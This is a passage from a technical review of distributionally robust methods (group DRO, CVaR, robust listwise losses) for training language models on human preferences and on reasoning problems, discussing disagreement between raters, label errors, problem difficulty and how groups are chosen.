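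In ordinary use nobody has rated the answers, so the method rewords each one, measures how much a reward model's score changes, and treats that change as a sign of disagreement between people. This check found 64 of the 100 prompts that people disagreed about most. The worst tenth is a tenth of the prompts, with ratings averaged over people, so its results can improve while the same raters stay dissatisfied throughout.

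### Difficulty levels in training for reasoning

Developers train models to reason by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Under group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several solutions to a problem and learns from how each solution's reward differs from the group's average reward. If the solutions are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

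In January 2026 Kishan Panaganti and colleagues applied group DRO to problems grouped by how often the current model solves them, giving more weight to groups that stay hard. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by about 10% in relative terms. The groups change as the model improves, so group DRO's guarantee for a fixed list of groups does not directly apply. Weight on problems that the model never solves is also wasted, as it is with noisy groups.

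Applying CVaR to individual solutions would add little, because when each solution is either right or wrong, CVaR depends only on the overall error rate. Applying it to problems, with each problem's failure rate as its loss, distinguishes a model that occasionally fails on each problem from one that always fails on the same tenth of problems.

### Minority views, mistakes and the choice of groups

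The ten people who preferred Y may have meant it, or they may have clicked the wrong button. In either case, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ can raise their share to one half, which makes the best margin zero. A method that corrects for label errors, if set to assume that one label in ten is wrong, instead attributes all ten dissenting answers to error and pushes the margin for X upwards without limit. When Jian and Yang reversed labels at random in their tests, the best results came from a correction of this kind by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes that labels are reversed at random.

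*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss for training on rankings of several answers. The loss gives weight $1-\rho$ to the recorded ranking and $\rho$ to the worst possible one, which is the reverse of the model's own ranking. This limits the model's confidence when labels are unreliable, and it largely preserved performance when labels were clean. But the loss gives no extra weight to the people who disagree, so it cannot replace methods that protect a minority.

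Group labels do not remove the difficulty. If one group always prefers X and a tiny second group answers at random, the second group's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero, and rises as the margin moves in either direction. Group DRO therefore keeps the margin at zero, and a few careless raters cancel the first group's unanimous preference. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, as Oren and colleagues did for topics, moves the margin to $\log 4$, or an 80% probability for X. This is better, but the developer has to know that the second group is careless rather than divided in its preferences.

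The choice of groups can also make the method useless. If 90% of people in each of two countries prefer X and 10% prefer Y, group DRO by country gives the same margin as ordinary training and doesn't help the people who prefer Y. Finer groups would separate these people from the majority, but each group would have fewer examples and be more likely to consist of errors. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that with very fine domains in pretraining, the adversary could put all its weight on a few bad examples. A worst-group rule also treats a small group that prefers abusive answers like any other, so someone has to decide which preferences count before the optimisation starts.

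The largest models in these experiments also have only about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and most of the tests on groups of people used even smaller models. The results may not hold for larger models, since DoReMi's proxy model got worse as it grew from 280 million to 1 billion parameters.
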